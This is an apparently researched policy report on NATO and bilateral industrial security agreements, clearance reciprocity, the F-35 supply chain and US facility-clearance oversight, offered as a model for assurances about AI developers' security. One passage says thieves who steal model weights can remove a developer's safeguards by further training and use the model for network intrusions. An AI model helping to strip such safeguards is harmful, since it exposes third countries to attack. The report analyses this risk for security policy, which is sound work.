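# Allied industrial security agreements and clearance reciprocity as a template for AI developers

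## Why do states let foreign companies hold their secrets?

Industrial security agreements between governments let companies in one country work with another country's classified information, which can be a drawing, a computer file, a conversation or a piece of machinery. NATO members have these agreements with one another and with partners outside the alliance, such as Australia. Each government checks the companies on its own territory and vouches to the other government for those it judges able to keep a secret. The practice goes back to NATO's first years, and weapons programmes with factories in several countries depend on it.

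### A fighter aircraft with parts from a dozen countries

The F-35 is a stealth fighter, shaped and coated to be hard to see on radar. Its prime contractor is the American company Lockheed Martin, whose *F-35 Lightning II Fast Facts* (2026) lists 20 participating countries and more than 1,310 aircraft delivered. Much of the work happens abroad. The British company BAE Systems builds the aft fuselage for all three versions at Samlesbury in England, where the plant can make 160 sets a year, according to the defence publisher Janes. The trade outlet Evertiq reported in 2014 that Norwegian industry was making the rudder and the pylon for air-to-air missiles. Army Recognition's *Rheinmetall starts German F-35 fuselage production line to strengthen European role* puts the supply chain at over 1,900 companies in about a dozen countries, with a new fuselage plant in Germany and final assembly lines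 at Cameri in Italy and Nagoya in Japan.

A factory needs drawings to make a rear fuselage, and on a stealth aircraft some of the drawings, tolerances and coating recipes are secret. An English plant that makes the part for an American aircraft therefore has to hold American secrets, under English security and among people whom American officials have never vetted.

Washington could have avoided this by building everything at home, but it would have had to do without its partners' money, since governments that pay into a programme usually want some of the work for their own industry. The F-35 Joint Program Office counts eight partner states, which share in production and further development, and separately lists the states that only buy the aircraft. There are also military reasons, since allied air forces that fly the same aircraft can share spares and repair shops. The Italian plant at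 Cameri already supports Norwegian and Dutch jets as well as Italian ones.

*Joint Strike Fighter Program* (U.S. Department of State, 2014), a memorandum signed in 2014 by the defence ministries of Australia, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, shows how the partners handle secrets. It covers the operational testing of the aircraft, not its production, but its security terms follow a pattern common to such projects. Classified material travels only through official government channels or others that the security authorities have approved. Before a company receives any, the authority of the country where the contract is awarded must clear the site and the staff where appropriate, brief the staff on their duties, and make sure that the company can protect the material. The same authority then inspects the site periodically, and it does all this on its own territory and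 under its own laws. If material goes missing, the governments investigate and tell each other what they found. The security terms do not entitle American inspectors to inspect a Dutch factory on their own authority; visitors from a partner country need authorisation and must follow the host's security rules.

### Levels of secrecy and the right to see

NATO sorts its classified information into four levels, according to the harm that officials expect from unauthorised disclosure.

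| Level | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| COSMIC TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave damage to NATO |
| NATO SECRET | Grave damage to NATO |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | Damage to NATO |
| NATO RESTRICTED | Detriment to NATO's interests or effectiveness |

The word COSMIC at the top of the scale dates from the early 1950s, when it was introduced as a special NATO marking, and for some years it appeared on papers of every level. In March 1955, according to the archivists' guide NATO's *Security Documents, 1952-1958*, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, agreed that holders could re-mark everything below TOP SECRET with the plain word "NATO". At the same meeting the Norwegian representative said his delegation had tried to abolish the RESTRICTED level, arguing that it was superfluous and defined vaguely enough to cause confusion. Other delegations had opposed the idea, and the level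 still exists. The boundary between RESTRICTED and CONFIDENTIAL matters to companies because their staff generally need clearances only for CONFIDENTIAL and above. National scales resemble NATO's but don't match it exactly (Britain dropped both CONFIDENTIAL and RESTRICTED in 2014), so two governments that exchange secrets have to agree which of their levels correspond.

A contract is seldom entirely secret. NATO's *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1974), a revision of the alliance's rules for industry, required officials to classify only the aspects of a contract that needed protection and to list them for the contractor in a "security aspects letter". For example, most of the work on a wing might be unclassified, with only a coating formula kept secret.

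Even someone with a high clearance may see a classified document only if they need it for a specific task, a condition officials call need-to-know. An engineer with a SECRET clearance who works on the rudder may not see the radar file. The condition limits how much any one careless or disloyal employee can give away.

Under originator control, whoever created classified information decides who else may receive it and how they may use it. This protects the state that shares, because a country such as Norway can't pass on a drawing it receives without the originator's consent. The rule can also favor the strongest partner. In the 2014 memorandum, which the U.S. Department of State published in its treaty series, the Australian, British and Dutch ministries agree not to transfer information they help generate in the joint testing, or items made from it, to any outside country without written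 American consent. The Pentagon may sell or transfer the same information and items, subject to the participants' disclosure laws.

Governments clear people and sites separately. A personnel security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level, based on their record, loyalties and vulnerabilities. A facility security clearance is the equivalent decision about a company site, based on factors such as its locks, computer networks, management and ownership. A project needs both, so a cleared engineer may not take a SECRET drawing to an uncleared office. A cleared factory can still employ cooks and painters without clearances if they stay out of certain rooms. NATO's 1974 definition of a facility included laboratories and universities as well as factories.

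### The governments behind the companies

In each state, a government body called the national security authority takes these decisions and answers to other states for protecting classified information. (This is not the US National Security Agency, an intelligence service with the same initials.) A designated security authority does the same job for industry. In Germany, the interior ministry is the national security authority and the economics ministry is the designated security authority, but in some other states one body does both jobs.

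Such authorities need considerable powers. Under the 1974 rules, every NATO member had to be able to make its security requirements binding on industry, inspect companies' compliance, and keep people it judged a security risk out of sensitive posts, or remove them. It also had to supply a certificate that a given site held a clearance when another member asked for one. Governments decide on clearances and report them to each other through a separate procedure, with its own forms and channels.

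The authorities also have a say in individual projects. The *JSF IOT&E MOU*, an earlier memorandum between the U.S. Department of Defense and the U.K. Ministry of Defence on testing the F-35, required the national or designated security authorities to approve the project's security instruction before any classified or controlled unclassified information changed hands. Controlled unclassified information is the American term for government information that is sensitive but not classified. The 2014 memorandum that replaced the earlier one gave this role to the military offices that run "special access" programmes, which have tighter rules than those for ordinary secrets. The office varies with the sensitivity of the work, but it always belongs to the government of the country where the company is located.

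A state that lets a foreign company hold its secrets relies on the government with jurisdiction over that company, rather than inspecting the company itself.

States rely on a foreign company's own government to oversee its security mainly because of jurisdiction. American officials cannot order a British company to change its locks, search British police records for its employees' convictions, or prosecute an employee under British law for selling a drawing, but the British government can. A state that insisted on sending its own inspectors would also have to expect foreign inspectors at home, and a plant with customers in ten countries could face ten inspections of the same safe. Relying on the other government is cheaper and less intrusive. However, the owner of the secret then depends on that government's account of the company, and that government has an interest in its own industry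 winning the contract, so it has a reason to overlook problems. Each government is restrained, if at all, by the fact that it has secrets in the other's factories or expects to.

### From a military pledge to a web of agreements

NATO members settled on this division of labour early. The alliance was eight months old when its military planners proposed a common security system in December 1949. The Council approved it the next month, and the member countries' chiefs of staff signed a short agreement (Iceland had no chief of staff). The signatories promised to make every effort to keep the classification another member had given its information, to safeguard that information, and to disclose it to no other nation without the originator's consent. They were evidently worried about commercial theft by allies as well as espionage by enemies, because they also promised not to exploit the information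 for non-military production and to protect patent rights in it.

Rules for companies came more slowly. A directive on employing firms in secret contracts followed in February 1952, and in 1953 the new NATO Security Committee, on which every member sat, began asking governments how they enforced security during such contracts. Meanwhile, the Council overhauled the general rules. The new version, adopted on 2 March 1955 as C-M(55)15, set basic principles and minimum standards for all members. Rules for industry were added only in March 1958, after a working group of Germans, Italians, Britons and Americans had drafted them and the other delegations had sent comments and accounts of their own practice.

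When the Council adopted the 1955 text, it recorded that one paragraph did not give the NATO Security Bureau, the alliance's small staff of security experts, any executive or other authority inside national systems. The members wanted common standards and advice but kept enforcement for themselves. The position was much the same under the 1974 rules, which let NATO's security office examine a factory working on certain alliance contracts only if the national authorities concerned agreed.

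A treaty later replaced the original pledge among chiefs of staff. The members concluded the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security of Information* in Brussels on 6 March 1997, and it entered into force on 16 August 1998. Each state must ratify, accept or approve it, which is a weightier commitment than a signature "at a military level". New members still accede individually. Sweden deposited its instrument of accession in Washington on 3 July 2024 and was bound by the agreement from 2 August, according to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Avtal mellan parterna i nordatlantiska fördraget om informationssäkerhet* (2024).

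NATO's rules cover the alliance's own information and what members exchange for its purposes. They do not cover secrets that the United States shares with Australia, or that two members exchange for a project of their own. Governments cover these through bilateral agreements to protect each other's classified information, which often include rules for companies. By 1974 such agreements were common enough that NATO's industrial rules included an annex on how long visits under bilateral arrangements took to process. The F-35 testing memorandum builds on these agreements by requiring the partners to store, handle, send and safeguard all its classified information in accordance with the security agreements between the United States and each of the other three governments. It also adds rules for the project, including duties to clear and inspect contractors, a security instruction and a classification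 guide.

The F-35's 20 participating countries would need 190 bilateral agreements if each wanted one with every other, but only 19 if all the secrets flowed to and from the United States. Real programmes fall somewhere in between, since a British company may have an Italian subcontractor, but the difference helps explain why so many of these agreements are with the United States.

### A different kind of secret

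Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also hold something that other states have reason to worry about, namely model weights. The weights are a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They are the main product of the computing the developer has paid for, and they are stored as a file. If someone copies that file, the developer cannot get the copy back. Whoever has it can run the model on suitable computers without paying to train it, and can often use further training to remove the restraints the developer built in.

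Theft of this kind can harm other countries. Suppose spies steal the weights of a powerful model from a company in one country. Their government, or a criminal group that gets the file from them, then uses the model to break into computer networks in a second country. The second country had no say in how the company guarded its servers and no right to inspect them. It may even have restrained its own developers because it believed foreign ones were secure. Washington is in a similar position with the plant at Samlesbury, but it can refuse to send the drawings, while the second country has nothing to withhold because it never owned the weights.

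Governments have had a way of managing the first predicament for some seventy years. At Samlesbury, the British government sets the rules, inspects the company and gives the Americans assurances they can act on. Could the state where an AI developer is based do the same for its neighbours? And would such assurances be credible between states that are not allies?

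## What do two allied governments promise each other in a security agreement?

In a general security agreement, which is a treaty-level agreement, two governments promise to protect each other's classified information. Many add an industrial security annex, which sets the rules for classified contracts with companies. The general agreement between Britain and the United States dates from 14 April 1961 and the annex from 18 April 1984, according to a later agreement between the two countries that the UK Government has published. When the British government vouches for the plant at Samlesbury, it is keeping promises the two countries made long before the F-35 was designed.

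Outsiders have not always been able to read these documents. When a member of Parliament asked for a copy of the 1961 agreement, the minister John Spellar replied in March 2000 that it was classified and that both governments would have to agree to release it (Hansard, 2000). American rules for contractors, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, do not list the countries that have such agreements with the United States, because some of those countries asked for confidentiality.

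The Netherlands is more open, and anyone can follow its promises to the United States clause by clause. The general agreement is in Overheid.nl's *Briefwisseling houdende een verdrag tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (1960), and the rules for industry are in Overheid.nl's *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations*. (Overheid.nl is the Dutch government's portal.)

### A short treaty and a longer arrangement

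The general agreement is a few pages long and is still in force. On 18 August 1960 the State Department sent the Dutch embassy in Washington a note, marked CONFIDENTIAL, proposing that the two governments apply NATO's security principles to all the classified information they exchanged. The Dutch chargé d'affaires accepted the same day. The agreement does not cover information that needs special terms, such as the atomic secrets Americans call Restricted Data.

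The Dutch and US defence ministries concluded the industrial arrangement on 13 March 2006, according to the Dutch treaty series version, Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Memorandum van overeenstemming tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Staten*. The arrangement replaced procedures from 1982 and applies whenever one ministry, or someone acting for it, places a classified contract in the other's country. Its drafters wrote new definitions because they considered the 1960 definitions outdated.

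This division of labour is common. In Canada, diplomats negotiate the general agreement and the procurement department negotiates the industrial one on behalf of Canadian companies, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *International security issues*, an archived chapter of the country's security manual. The United States negotiates industrial annexes only "on occasion", so not every partner has both, according to an American industrial security letter on the Federation of American Scientists website. Agreements for particular weapons programmes refer to the general texts or repeat their substance.

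### Matching the levels

The table shows how the Dutch and American levels correspond. It also gives the equivalents in two other American agreements, one with Japan (*Agreement Between The Government Of Japan And The Government Of The United*, "The World and Japan" Database, 2007) and one with Latvia (*Agreement between the Government of the Republic of Latvia and the Government*, Government of Latvia).

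| United States | Netherlands | Japan (2007) | Latvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | STG. ZEER GEHEIM | Kimitsu, or Bouei Himitsu (Kimitsu) | SEVIŠĶI SLEPENI |
| SECRET | STG. GEHEIM | Gokuhi, or Bouei Himitsu | SLEPENI |
| CONFIDENTIAL | STG. CONFIDENTIEEL | Hi | KONFIDENCIĀLI |
| No equivalent | DEPARTEMENTAAL-VERTROUWELIJK | None listed | DIENESTA VAJADZĪBĀM |

Japan has two entries in some rows because in 2007 it used one scale for "defence secrets" under its Self-Defense Forces Law and another for other military information. The bottom row shows a level that the Netherlands and Latvia have but the United States lacks, so the Dutch and Latvian agreements each have an appendix on how American officials should handle information at that level. The rules for it are much looser. A Dutch company needs no clearance to work with DEPARTEMENTAAL-VERTROUWELIJK papers and may send them over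 the internet with encryption that both governments accept. If no approved system is available, its staff may discuss them on an ordinary international telephone line.

### How much protection is "substantially the same"?

Under the 1960 agreement, the recipient promises to give information substantially the same protection as the sender does. The wording varies by treaty. The Japanese and American governments promised "substantially equivalent" protection. Sweden, then outside NATO, promised the United States an "equivalent" degree of protection in Utrikesdepartementet's *Överenskommelse med Amerikas Förenta Stater om sekretesskydd av militär information* (1981). The 2006 Dutch arrangement and the Latvian text both promise "at least equivalent" protection.

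None of these agreements contains a measure of equivalence, such as a grade of safe or a number of years that a background check must cover. Under the more practical test for contracts in the 1960 notes, the government of the country where the work takes place protects the material by the standards it applies to its own information at the same level. An American SECRET drawing in a Dutch factory is therefore protected as a Dutch secret would be. That protection is as good as the drawing would get in the United States only if the Dutch rules are as strict as the American ones, and the table of equivalent levels is based on the assumption that they are.

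National law can also limit these promises. Japan and the United States agree to protect each other's information only as far as the terms of their agreement are consistent with the recipient's own laws. If either government changes its laws in a way that affects the agreement, it must notify the other, and the two then consult about amendments. The Latvian text has a similar duty to notify, but adds that changes in domestic law do not affect the obligations, so its wording is safer for a government sending secrets.

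### Third parties and other uses

Originator control appears in these agreements as the third-party rule. In 1960 the Dutch and American governments promised not to disclose each other's information to a third government without prior consent. The 2006 arrangement also covers individuals, so neither side may pass information at CONFIDENTIAL or above to a citizen of a third country without the sender's written consent, even if that person works for a cleared contractor. A Dutch firm therefore needs Washington's permission to put a Belgian engineer on a secret American contract, even though Belgium is an ally of both countries.

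Owners, like employees, can be a security risk. Foreign ownership, control or influence means ties to foreign owners, lenders or governments that could let them steer a company or gain access to its secrets. A Dutch firm controlled by investors from a third country may work with American secrets only if enforceable measures prevent the investors from gaining access to them, or if the US government has agreed to that access.

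The two ministries also help each other enforce their rules on foreign ownership. The Pentagon uses Special Security Arrangements to let some foreign-owned American companies do secret work while limiting what the foreign parent can see and decide. The Dutch ministry agreed to oversee the board resolutions that Dutch companies pass in connection with these arrangements, and to help the Pentagon investigate alleged violations. It did so on the stated understanding that the Pentagon would do the same for the Dutch rules.

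Recipients may use information only for the purpose for which it was sent. Dutch engineers who receive a drawing to help them repair an engine may not use it to design a competing one. Both governments also agree to respect patents, copyrights and trade secrets in the material. The 2006 text does not authorize anyone to use or disclose information covered by such private rights without the owner's written consent. Companies often own the commercial rights to military secrets and have their own reasons to fear foreign rivals.

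### From one government's custody to the other's

At CONFIDENTIAL and above, Dutch and American officials normally pass material from one government to the other by diplomatic or military courier, so a company may not simply mail a secret drawing to its foreign partner. The officials may use other channels only if they jointly agree in writing. The communications security authorities of both countries must first approve any equipment used to send the material electronically.

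The Japanese and Latvian agreements specify that classified papers travel in two sealed envelopes, one inside the other. The inner envelope shows the classification. The outer one shows only addresses and a control number, so that a thief cannot tell that the contents are classified. The final recipient signs a receipt and returns it to the sender.

This procedure is slow, and the Canadian chapter advises companies with delivery deadlines to check the schedule of the diplomatic bag. But the procedure ensures that one government is responsible for the material at any moment. Under the Latvian text, the sender is responsible until it formally transfers custody to the recipient, who then becomes responsible.

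### Who judges the company, and who may look?

As with the F-35, the host government vets the company. Before the Pentagon places a classified contract with a Dutch firm, it asks the Dutch defence ministry for a security assurance, a written statement that the site holds a clearance at the right level. By giving the assurance, the ministry promises that the company will protect the information and that Dutch officials will monitor and enforce that protection. The Pentagon puts standard security clauses into the contract and sends the relevant parts to the ministry, so that Dutch inspectors know what they are supervising.

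The Americans do not have to rely on that statement alone. If the Dutch later learn something damaging about the site or a cleared employee, they must tell the Pentagon and explain what they intend to do. They must also give their reasons if they suspend or revoke a clearance. The Pentagon can ask for a review if it explains why it wants one, but the Dutch conduct the review. The Pentagon cannot revoke a Dutch clearance itself and can only decline to send the company anything.

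Visits give the government that sends information a limited view of how the other protects it. Under the 1960 notes, each government lets the other's security experts visit periodically, "when it is mutually convenient", to discuss procedures and facilities with its security authorities. The hosts must help the visitors determine whether the visiting government's information is adequately protected. Japan and the United States agreed in 2007 that such visits would follow prior consultation and take place at mutually agreed venues. Neither agreement gives the visitors a right to arrive unannounced or to choose a factory over the host's objection, so they can learn more about how the host's system is meant to work than about daily practice in a particular plant.

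### When a secret goes missing

A recipient that loses classified information, or suspects that someone has compromised it, must tell the sender immediately. The recipient then investigates, with the sender's help if necessary, and reports what happened and what it has done to prevent a recurrence.

The Multinational Industrial Security Working Group, in which officials from NATO countries agree standard procedures, wrote a model security instruction for multinational projects (MISWG 1989, amended 1993). Under the instruction, a breach report should describe the circumstances, the dates and the information concerned, and grade the likelihood of compromise as certain, probable, possible or unlikely. The country that had custody of the information leads the investigation and deals with the breach under its own laws.

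This is uncomfortable for the investigating government, since a thorough inquiry may show that its own inspectors missed something. The agreements provide no independent investigator, and the owner of the secret has little chance of discovering a loss that the other side has failed to notice or chosen not to report.

The governments also do not offer each other compensation for lost secrets. The clauses on money in the Dutch and American texts concern routine expenses. Each government pays for its own inspections, and the customer pays for special packing or transport under a contract. No clause in the 1960 notes or the main text of the 2006 arrangement requires the recipient to pay for a secret it has lost. If spies copy an American coating formula in a Dutch factory, the Americans bear the military loss, even though Dutch officials approved and inspected the factory. The Dutch government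 loses some credibility and perhaps future contracts, and the company may lose its clearance.

A better remedy for a lost secret would be hard to design, because nobody can give the secret back and its value may depend on whether a war takes place. A government with unlimited liability for each lost drawing might also refuse to let its companies take the work, or might be slower to report a loss.

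### No court to turn to

The 2006 arrangement between the Dutch and American ministries creates no rights or obligations under international law, and the ministries undertook not to try to enforce it before any domestic, third-party or international tribunal. They settle disagreements by discussion. The 1960 notes are an agreement between the two governments, and the Dutch publish them as a treaty, but they contain no procedure for disputes. The Latvian text imposes binding duties, but neither side may refer a breach to a court or tribunal.

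Governments have a reason to keep disputes over mishandled secrets away from judges. To prove that an ally had mishandled a secret, the government that owned it would have to explain to outsiders what the secret was and why it mattered.

Governments must keep protecting the information they already hold after an agreement ends. Either ministry can end the Dutch and American arrangement with six months' notice, but both must go on protecting everything exchanged under it, including material sent after the notice. The agreement with Japan renews every year unless one side gives 90 days' notice, and its protections also continue after it ends. Under the Latvian agreement, a government may not let protection lapse for lack of money. These clauses matter because each government still holds the other's information if relations worsen. But the owner must then rely on a former partner's good faith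 when it has the least reason to expect it.

### The NATO agreement

In NATO's 1997 agreement, all the allies make similar promises in fewer words. Article 1, as printed by the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, covers classified information that NATO originates, that members submit to it, or that one member gives another in support of a NATO programme, project or contract. Members must protect this information, keep its classification, use it only for the purposes of the North Atlantic Treaty, and obtain the originator's consent before disclosing it outside the alliance. This last promise is weaker than the usual bilateral one, which also requires consent before disclosure to other allies.

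Article 2 requires each member to have a national security authority for NATO activities and to apply standards that ensure a common degree of protection. Under Article 3, members must clear all nationals whose official duties require or may give them access to information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above before they take up those duties. The check must establish whether the person's loyalty and trustworthiness make the risk of giving them access acceptable. Members help each other with these checks on request.

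The treaty has no articles on contractors, reports of loss, visits by security officials, courts or penalties. NATO's separate security rules cover contractors, and Article 5 leaves members free to make further agreements about their own information, as the Dutch and Americans have done. Under Article 9, a member can leave with a year's notice but remains bound by obligations it has already taken on.

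The European Union has a parallel system for its own classified information and makes agreements with outside states in its own name. Its agreement with the United States, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2007/274/JHA* (2007), covers much the same subjects as agreements between two governments, including classification levels, personnel clearances and the transfer of custody.

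### Permission to share, and the power to stop

These agreements set out how a recipient must treat information that the owner decides to send, but none obliges a government to hand over a particular secret. When the United States signed a general security agreement with Georgia in 2017, the State Department called it a "legal foundation" for sharing intelligence (Civil.ge, 2017). Under the UK Government's *UK Australia USA Agreement Exchange Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2024), each of the three countries "may" communicate information about submarine reactors, provided it judges that doing so poses no unreasonable risk to it. In the Canadian procedure, officials had to find that each release supported an authorised government programme, and a review could take up to 30 days even with an agreement in place.

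Two governments can sign a security agreement long before their companies exchange secrets, as India's case shows. India's 2002 agreement with the United States covered the defence ministry and state-owned manufacturers, but not private companies. After several years of negotiation, the two governments signed an industrial security annex in December 2019. The Hindu reported that this would allow partnerships between American and private Indian firms, notably in the competition to supply 114 fighter jets. But according to Janes, officials later held five days of talks on the protocol for exchanging classified information between companies, and were still preparing a "roadmap" for carrying out the annex.

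Because supply is voluntary, an owner who loses confidence can stop it at once, without waiting for the agreement to expire or proving a breach. This is the system's main sanction, and it can be severe for a country whose air force depends on American software or whose factories depend on American drawings. But it cannot recover what has already leaked, and it may hurt the state that uses it. Washington could hardly cut off Samlesbury without putting its own aircraft deliveries at risk. Governments can also use the threat for reasons unrelated to security, as South Korea did in 2019 when it moved to end its agreement with Japan during a trade dispute.

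A government accepts such weak remedies partly because it both sends and receives secrets. If the Pentagon demanded damages for secrets lost in Dutch factories, it would have to offer the same for Dutch secrets lost in American ones. Each ministry also has a reason to protect the other's papers, because if it is careless, it could lose future deliveries and the other ministry could become careless in return.

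The clauses are nearly always symmetrical, but the two governments seldom have equal stakes. The United States probably has far more at stake in the secrets Latvia holds for it than Latvia has in those the United States holds, so Latvia's fear of having its own secrets mishandled in return does little to protect American ones. Its wish to keep receiving American secrets probably does more. Neither motive carries over easily to AI, because a state worried about another country's frontier AI developer usually has no supply to cut off and, unless it has such a developer of its own, holds nothing comparable that the other government needs it to protect.

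## How does one government vouch for a company to another?

Before an American company can send a NATO SECRET drawing to a factory in Norway, the Norwegian government must confirm that the factory holds a facility security clearance at that level. NATO's *Directive on Classified Project and Industrial Security* (2015), which binds every member, sets out how governments grant these clearances and report them to each other. It is the fifth revision, and no later one appears to be public. Bulgaria's national security authority, DKSI, still includes it in its published list of NATO rules.

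### What a government checks first

Under paragraph 37 of the directive, the national security authority or designated security authority assesses four things before it clears a site:

- the integrity and probity of the company
- the personal clearances of the owners, directors, managers and employees who will see the secrets or supervise the contract
- foreign ownership, control or influence, which the authority must reduce to an acceptable level where necessary
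- the security arrangements at the site, which must comply with NATO's rules

The directive does not define integrity or probity, so each country decides whether, for example, an old fraud conviction should disqualify a company. A company also cannot be cleared unless the people who run its secret work can be cleared.

Paragraph 39 adds minimum criteria for issuing any clearance. The company must have security processes that cover all of NATO's requirements, its managers and staff with access must hold confirmed clearances, and it must appoint a facility security officer who can report to the authority. Finally, as in the 1974 requirement, the government must be able to bind companies to its security rules and inspect them. A state whose law gave officials no right to enter a private factory therefore could not properly issue a clearance.

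The facility security officer is the authority's main contact inside the company. The officer must be a cleared employee and a citizen of a NATO country, and must be one of the site's managers or report directly to one. Duties include briefing staff, making spot checks, opening the first inquiry into any breach and reporting suspected espionage. The government therefore depends heavily on someone paid by a company that may prefer to keep problems quiet.

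These are minimum standards, and an authority may demand more. The directive's rules on clearances set no interval between inspections and no common period of validity. In some member states clearances have no expiry date.

### A Norwegian bid for an American subcontract

Suppose an American prime contractor on a NATO programme wants a Norwegian firm to machine a missile part from drawings classified NATO SECRET. Whether the firm needs a clearance before it bids depends on what it must see to prepare the bid, and where. If it needs the drawings on its own premises, it must already be cleared. If it can price the work from an unclassified description, it may bid without a clearance, but the tender documents must state that it will need one to win the contract. The prime contractor could also let bidders read the drawings at its own offices, in which case only the people who travel there need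 clearances. The last two options let in firms that have never done secret work, which would otherwise be shut out for lack of a clearance they could get only by winning a contract.

To ask about the firm, the American company must go through the American security authority, which sends Norway's national security authority a one-page form called the Facility Security Clearance Information Sheet (FSCIS). The form may pass only between governments or between a government and a NATO body. Its contents are normally unclassified, so officials can send it electronically.

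The Americans fill in the top half of the form with the firm's name and address, its security officer and the reason for the request. They tick the level of clearance they need, and whether the firm must also be able to store classified material or process it on its computers. They can ask the Norwegians to start clearing the firm if it doesn't meet these requirements. The Norwegians correct any errors, fill in the bottom half and return the form to the American authority, which can then tell the prime contractor whether it may go ahead. The Norwegians should answer within five working days, or three in urgent cases.

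That deadline applies only to the answer. If the firm has no clearance, the Norwegians tick a box saying they have begun the process, and they should estimate how long it will take. The prime contractor normally has to wait for the clearance before awarding the contract. In exceptional cases it may let the firm start on the parts classified NATO RESTRICTED, provided the contract ends if the clearance is refused. If the Norwegians find the firm ineligible, the Americans cannot award it the contract.

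Once the firm is cleared, the contract must specify what it has to protect. A large programme has a detailed security instruction, and a smaller contract or a subcontract has a security aspects letter with a checklist of the classified elements. NATO's model letter also sets out the firm's main duties. The firm must keep a record of its cleared employees on the project, limit copying to a minimum and use the information only for this contract. It needs approval before negotiating with a subcontractor who might see classified information. If it breaks the rules, it can lose the contract without reimbursement. The American authority sends its Norwegian counterpart a copy of the letter for use in inspections.

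The procedure is lighter for NATO RESTRICTED drawings. Norway does not require a clearance for them, although a Norwegian firm must notify its authority of the contract. Nine of the 28 member states listed in the directive, including Denmark and the United States, require a facility clearance at this level, at least for some contracts. The directive also lets a company approve its own computer network for RESTRICTED work. The company checks the network against a list of requirements (passwords must have at least nine characters, for example) and gives the customer an attestation, which is a signed statement that the network meets the requirements, not a test that its security works. The company must test its system periodically, and officials may audit it, but the customer can accept the statement without an outside check.

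In addition to the form, a firm in a country outside NATO would need its country to have a security agreement with NATO or with a member state that sponsors the contract. If the agreement were with the sponsor, the sponsor would also have to give NATO a written assurance, signed on behalf of the firm's country, that the country will protect NATO's secrets as strictly as it has agreed to protect the sponsor's.

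### When the company changes

A clearance describes a company at one moment, but companies are sold, move and replace their directors. The security officer must therefore report these changes to the national authority, which decides whether they threaten the secrets at the site and, if so, what the company must do to keep its clearance.

If the Norwegians change or withdraw the clearance, paragraph 45 requires them to immediately notify every authority and NATO programme office to which they have confirmed it. The contract must contain a clause allowing termination if the clearance is revoked, but termination is not automatic. The American company can wait if, for example, the firm has only lost its security officer and expects to appoint another. If the contract ends, the firm must return the drawings unless it has written permission to keep or destroy them.

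Unlike the 2006 arrangement between the Dutch and American defence ministries, paragraph 45 does not require the authority to explain its decision. The form commits the issuing authority to report changes to the information on it, but that information does not include ownership. If an investor from a third country bought the Norwegian firm and the Norwegian authority found a satisfactory way to contain the risk, the clearance would stand, and the directive's rules on changes to clearances would not require anyone to tell the Americans.

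### The American system

In the United States, eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to every executive department and to the companies, universities and other bodies to which they give classified information. The regulation calls a facility security clearance an "entity eligibility determination", though most officials and companies use the older term.

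The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, clears and inspects most of these companies. It covers an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of American classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a review by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. It needs a government agency or an already cleared company to sponsor it, normally because a particular contract requires access to secrets. DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications from sponsors a year and returns 67 per cent as incomplete, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment website. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) found, from interviews, questionnaires and focus groups with industry, that agencies were often unwilling to sponsor companies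 or did not understand how.

The company's key managers must also obtain personnel clearances. These managers include the most senior manager, the facility security officer and the official responsible for guarding against disloyal or careless insiders. Clearing them can take longer than checking the company itself. The news site ClearanceJobs has reported that the full process for industry applicants takes 197 days for a first SECRET clearance and 243 days for TOP SECRET.

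A company with an American clearance needs separate approval of its site's safeguards before it can keep classified material there. According to GAO, about 8,000 of the more than 12,500 cleared facilities hold no classified material and have no classified computer systems. Their staff do classified work at government offices or at other companies. MITRE found that the term "facility clearance" confused newcomers, who took it to mean approval of a building, and recommended "entity clearance" instead. Mutual recognition can fail even within a single government. One company that an intelligence agency had already cleared went through the entire process again because it did not realise that its approval was equivalent to the one the Pentagon wanted.

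### How often do inspectors come?

Pentagon guidance sets a baseline of one security review every 12 or 18 months. Inspectors examine the company's procedures, training, records and classified computer systems, in person or remotely, then rate its security and set deadlines for correcting faults. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can invalidate or revoke the company's clearance over serious faults.

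DCSA has fallen far short of this baseline in recent years. It completed 49 reviews in fiscal year 2021 and 2,775 in 2022, when the pandemic restricted visits and it monitored many companies by other means. It completed 3,618 in 2023, 4,692 in 2024 and 4,634 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the average site would wait about two years and eight months between reviews. According to GAO, DCSA was responsible for reviewing 9,611 sites in 2023 and completed only about a third of the required reviews.

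The delays probably raise the security risk. DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. The agency had a reason to stress the danger, since in 2023 it proposed adding more than 400 inspectors and supervisors. But participants in 10 of GAO's 12 focus groups with DCSA's regional staff also said that long intervals raised the risk. By September 2025 the Pentagon office that oversees DCSA had not adopted the staffing proposal, citing a lack of supporting data. At the end of fiscal year 2025 the agency had 1,032 open vulnerabilities, most of them less than 90 days old.

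Inspectors also differ in their judgements. Companies told MITRE that DCSA's regional offices interpreted the same rules differently, so an operating system upgrade might require full reapproval in one region and only some test results in another. One space company said officials had told it to build two identical launch pads, one for government payloads and one for commercial ones. These complaints come from companies that would benefit from lighter rules, but DCSA has not dismissed them. At a public meeting in March 2026, its representative said the agency was aiming for a consistent process while allowing different outcomes where risks differed, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

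DCSA publishes no standard time for a clearance. In its plan for the next two years, DCSA (2026) aims to complete the vetting for clearances and foreign ownership within 14 days of receiving a full application in 90 per cent of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. These targets depend on a new computer system that the agency expects to have in full use by the end of fiscal year 2027. They don't include the months a company may spend preparing its application.

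### Companies with foreign owners

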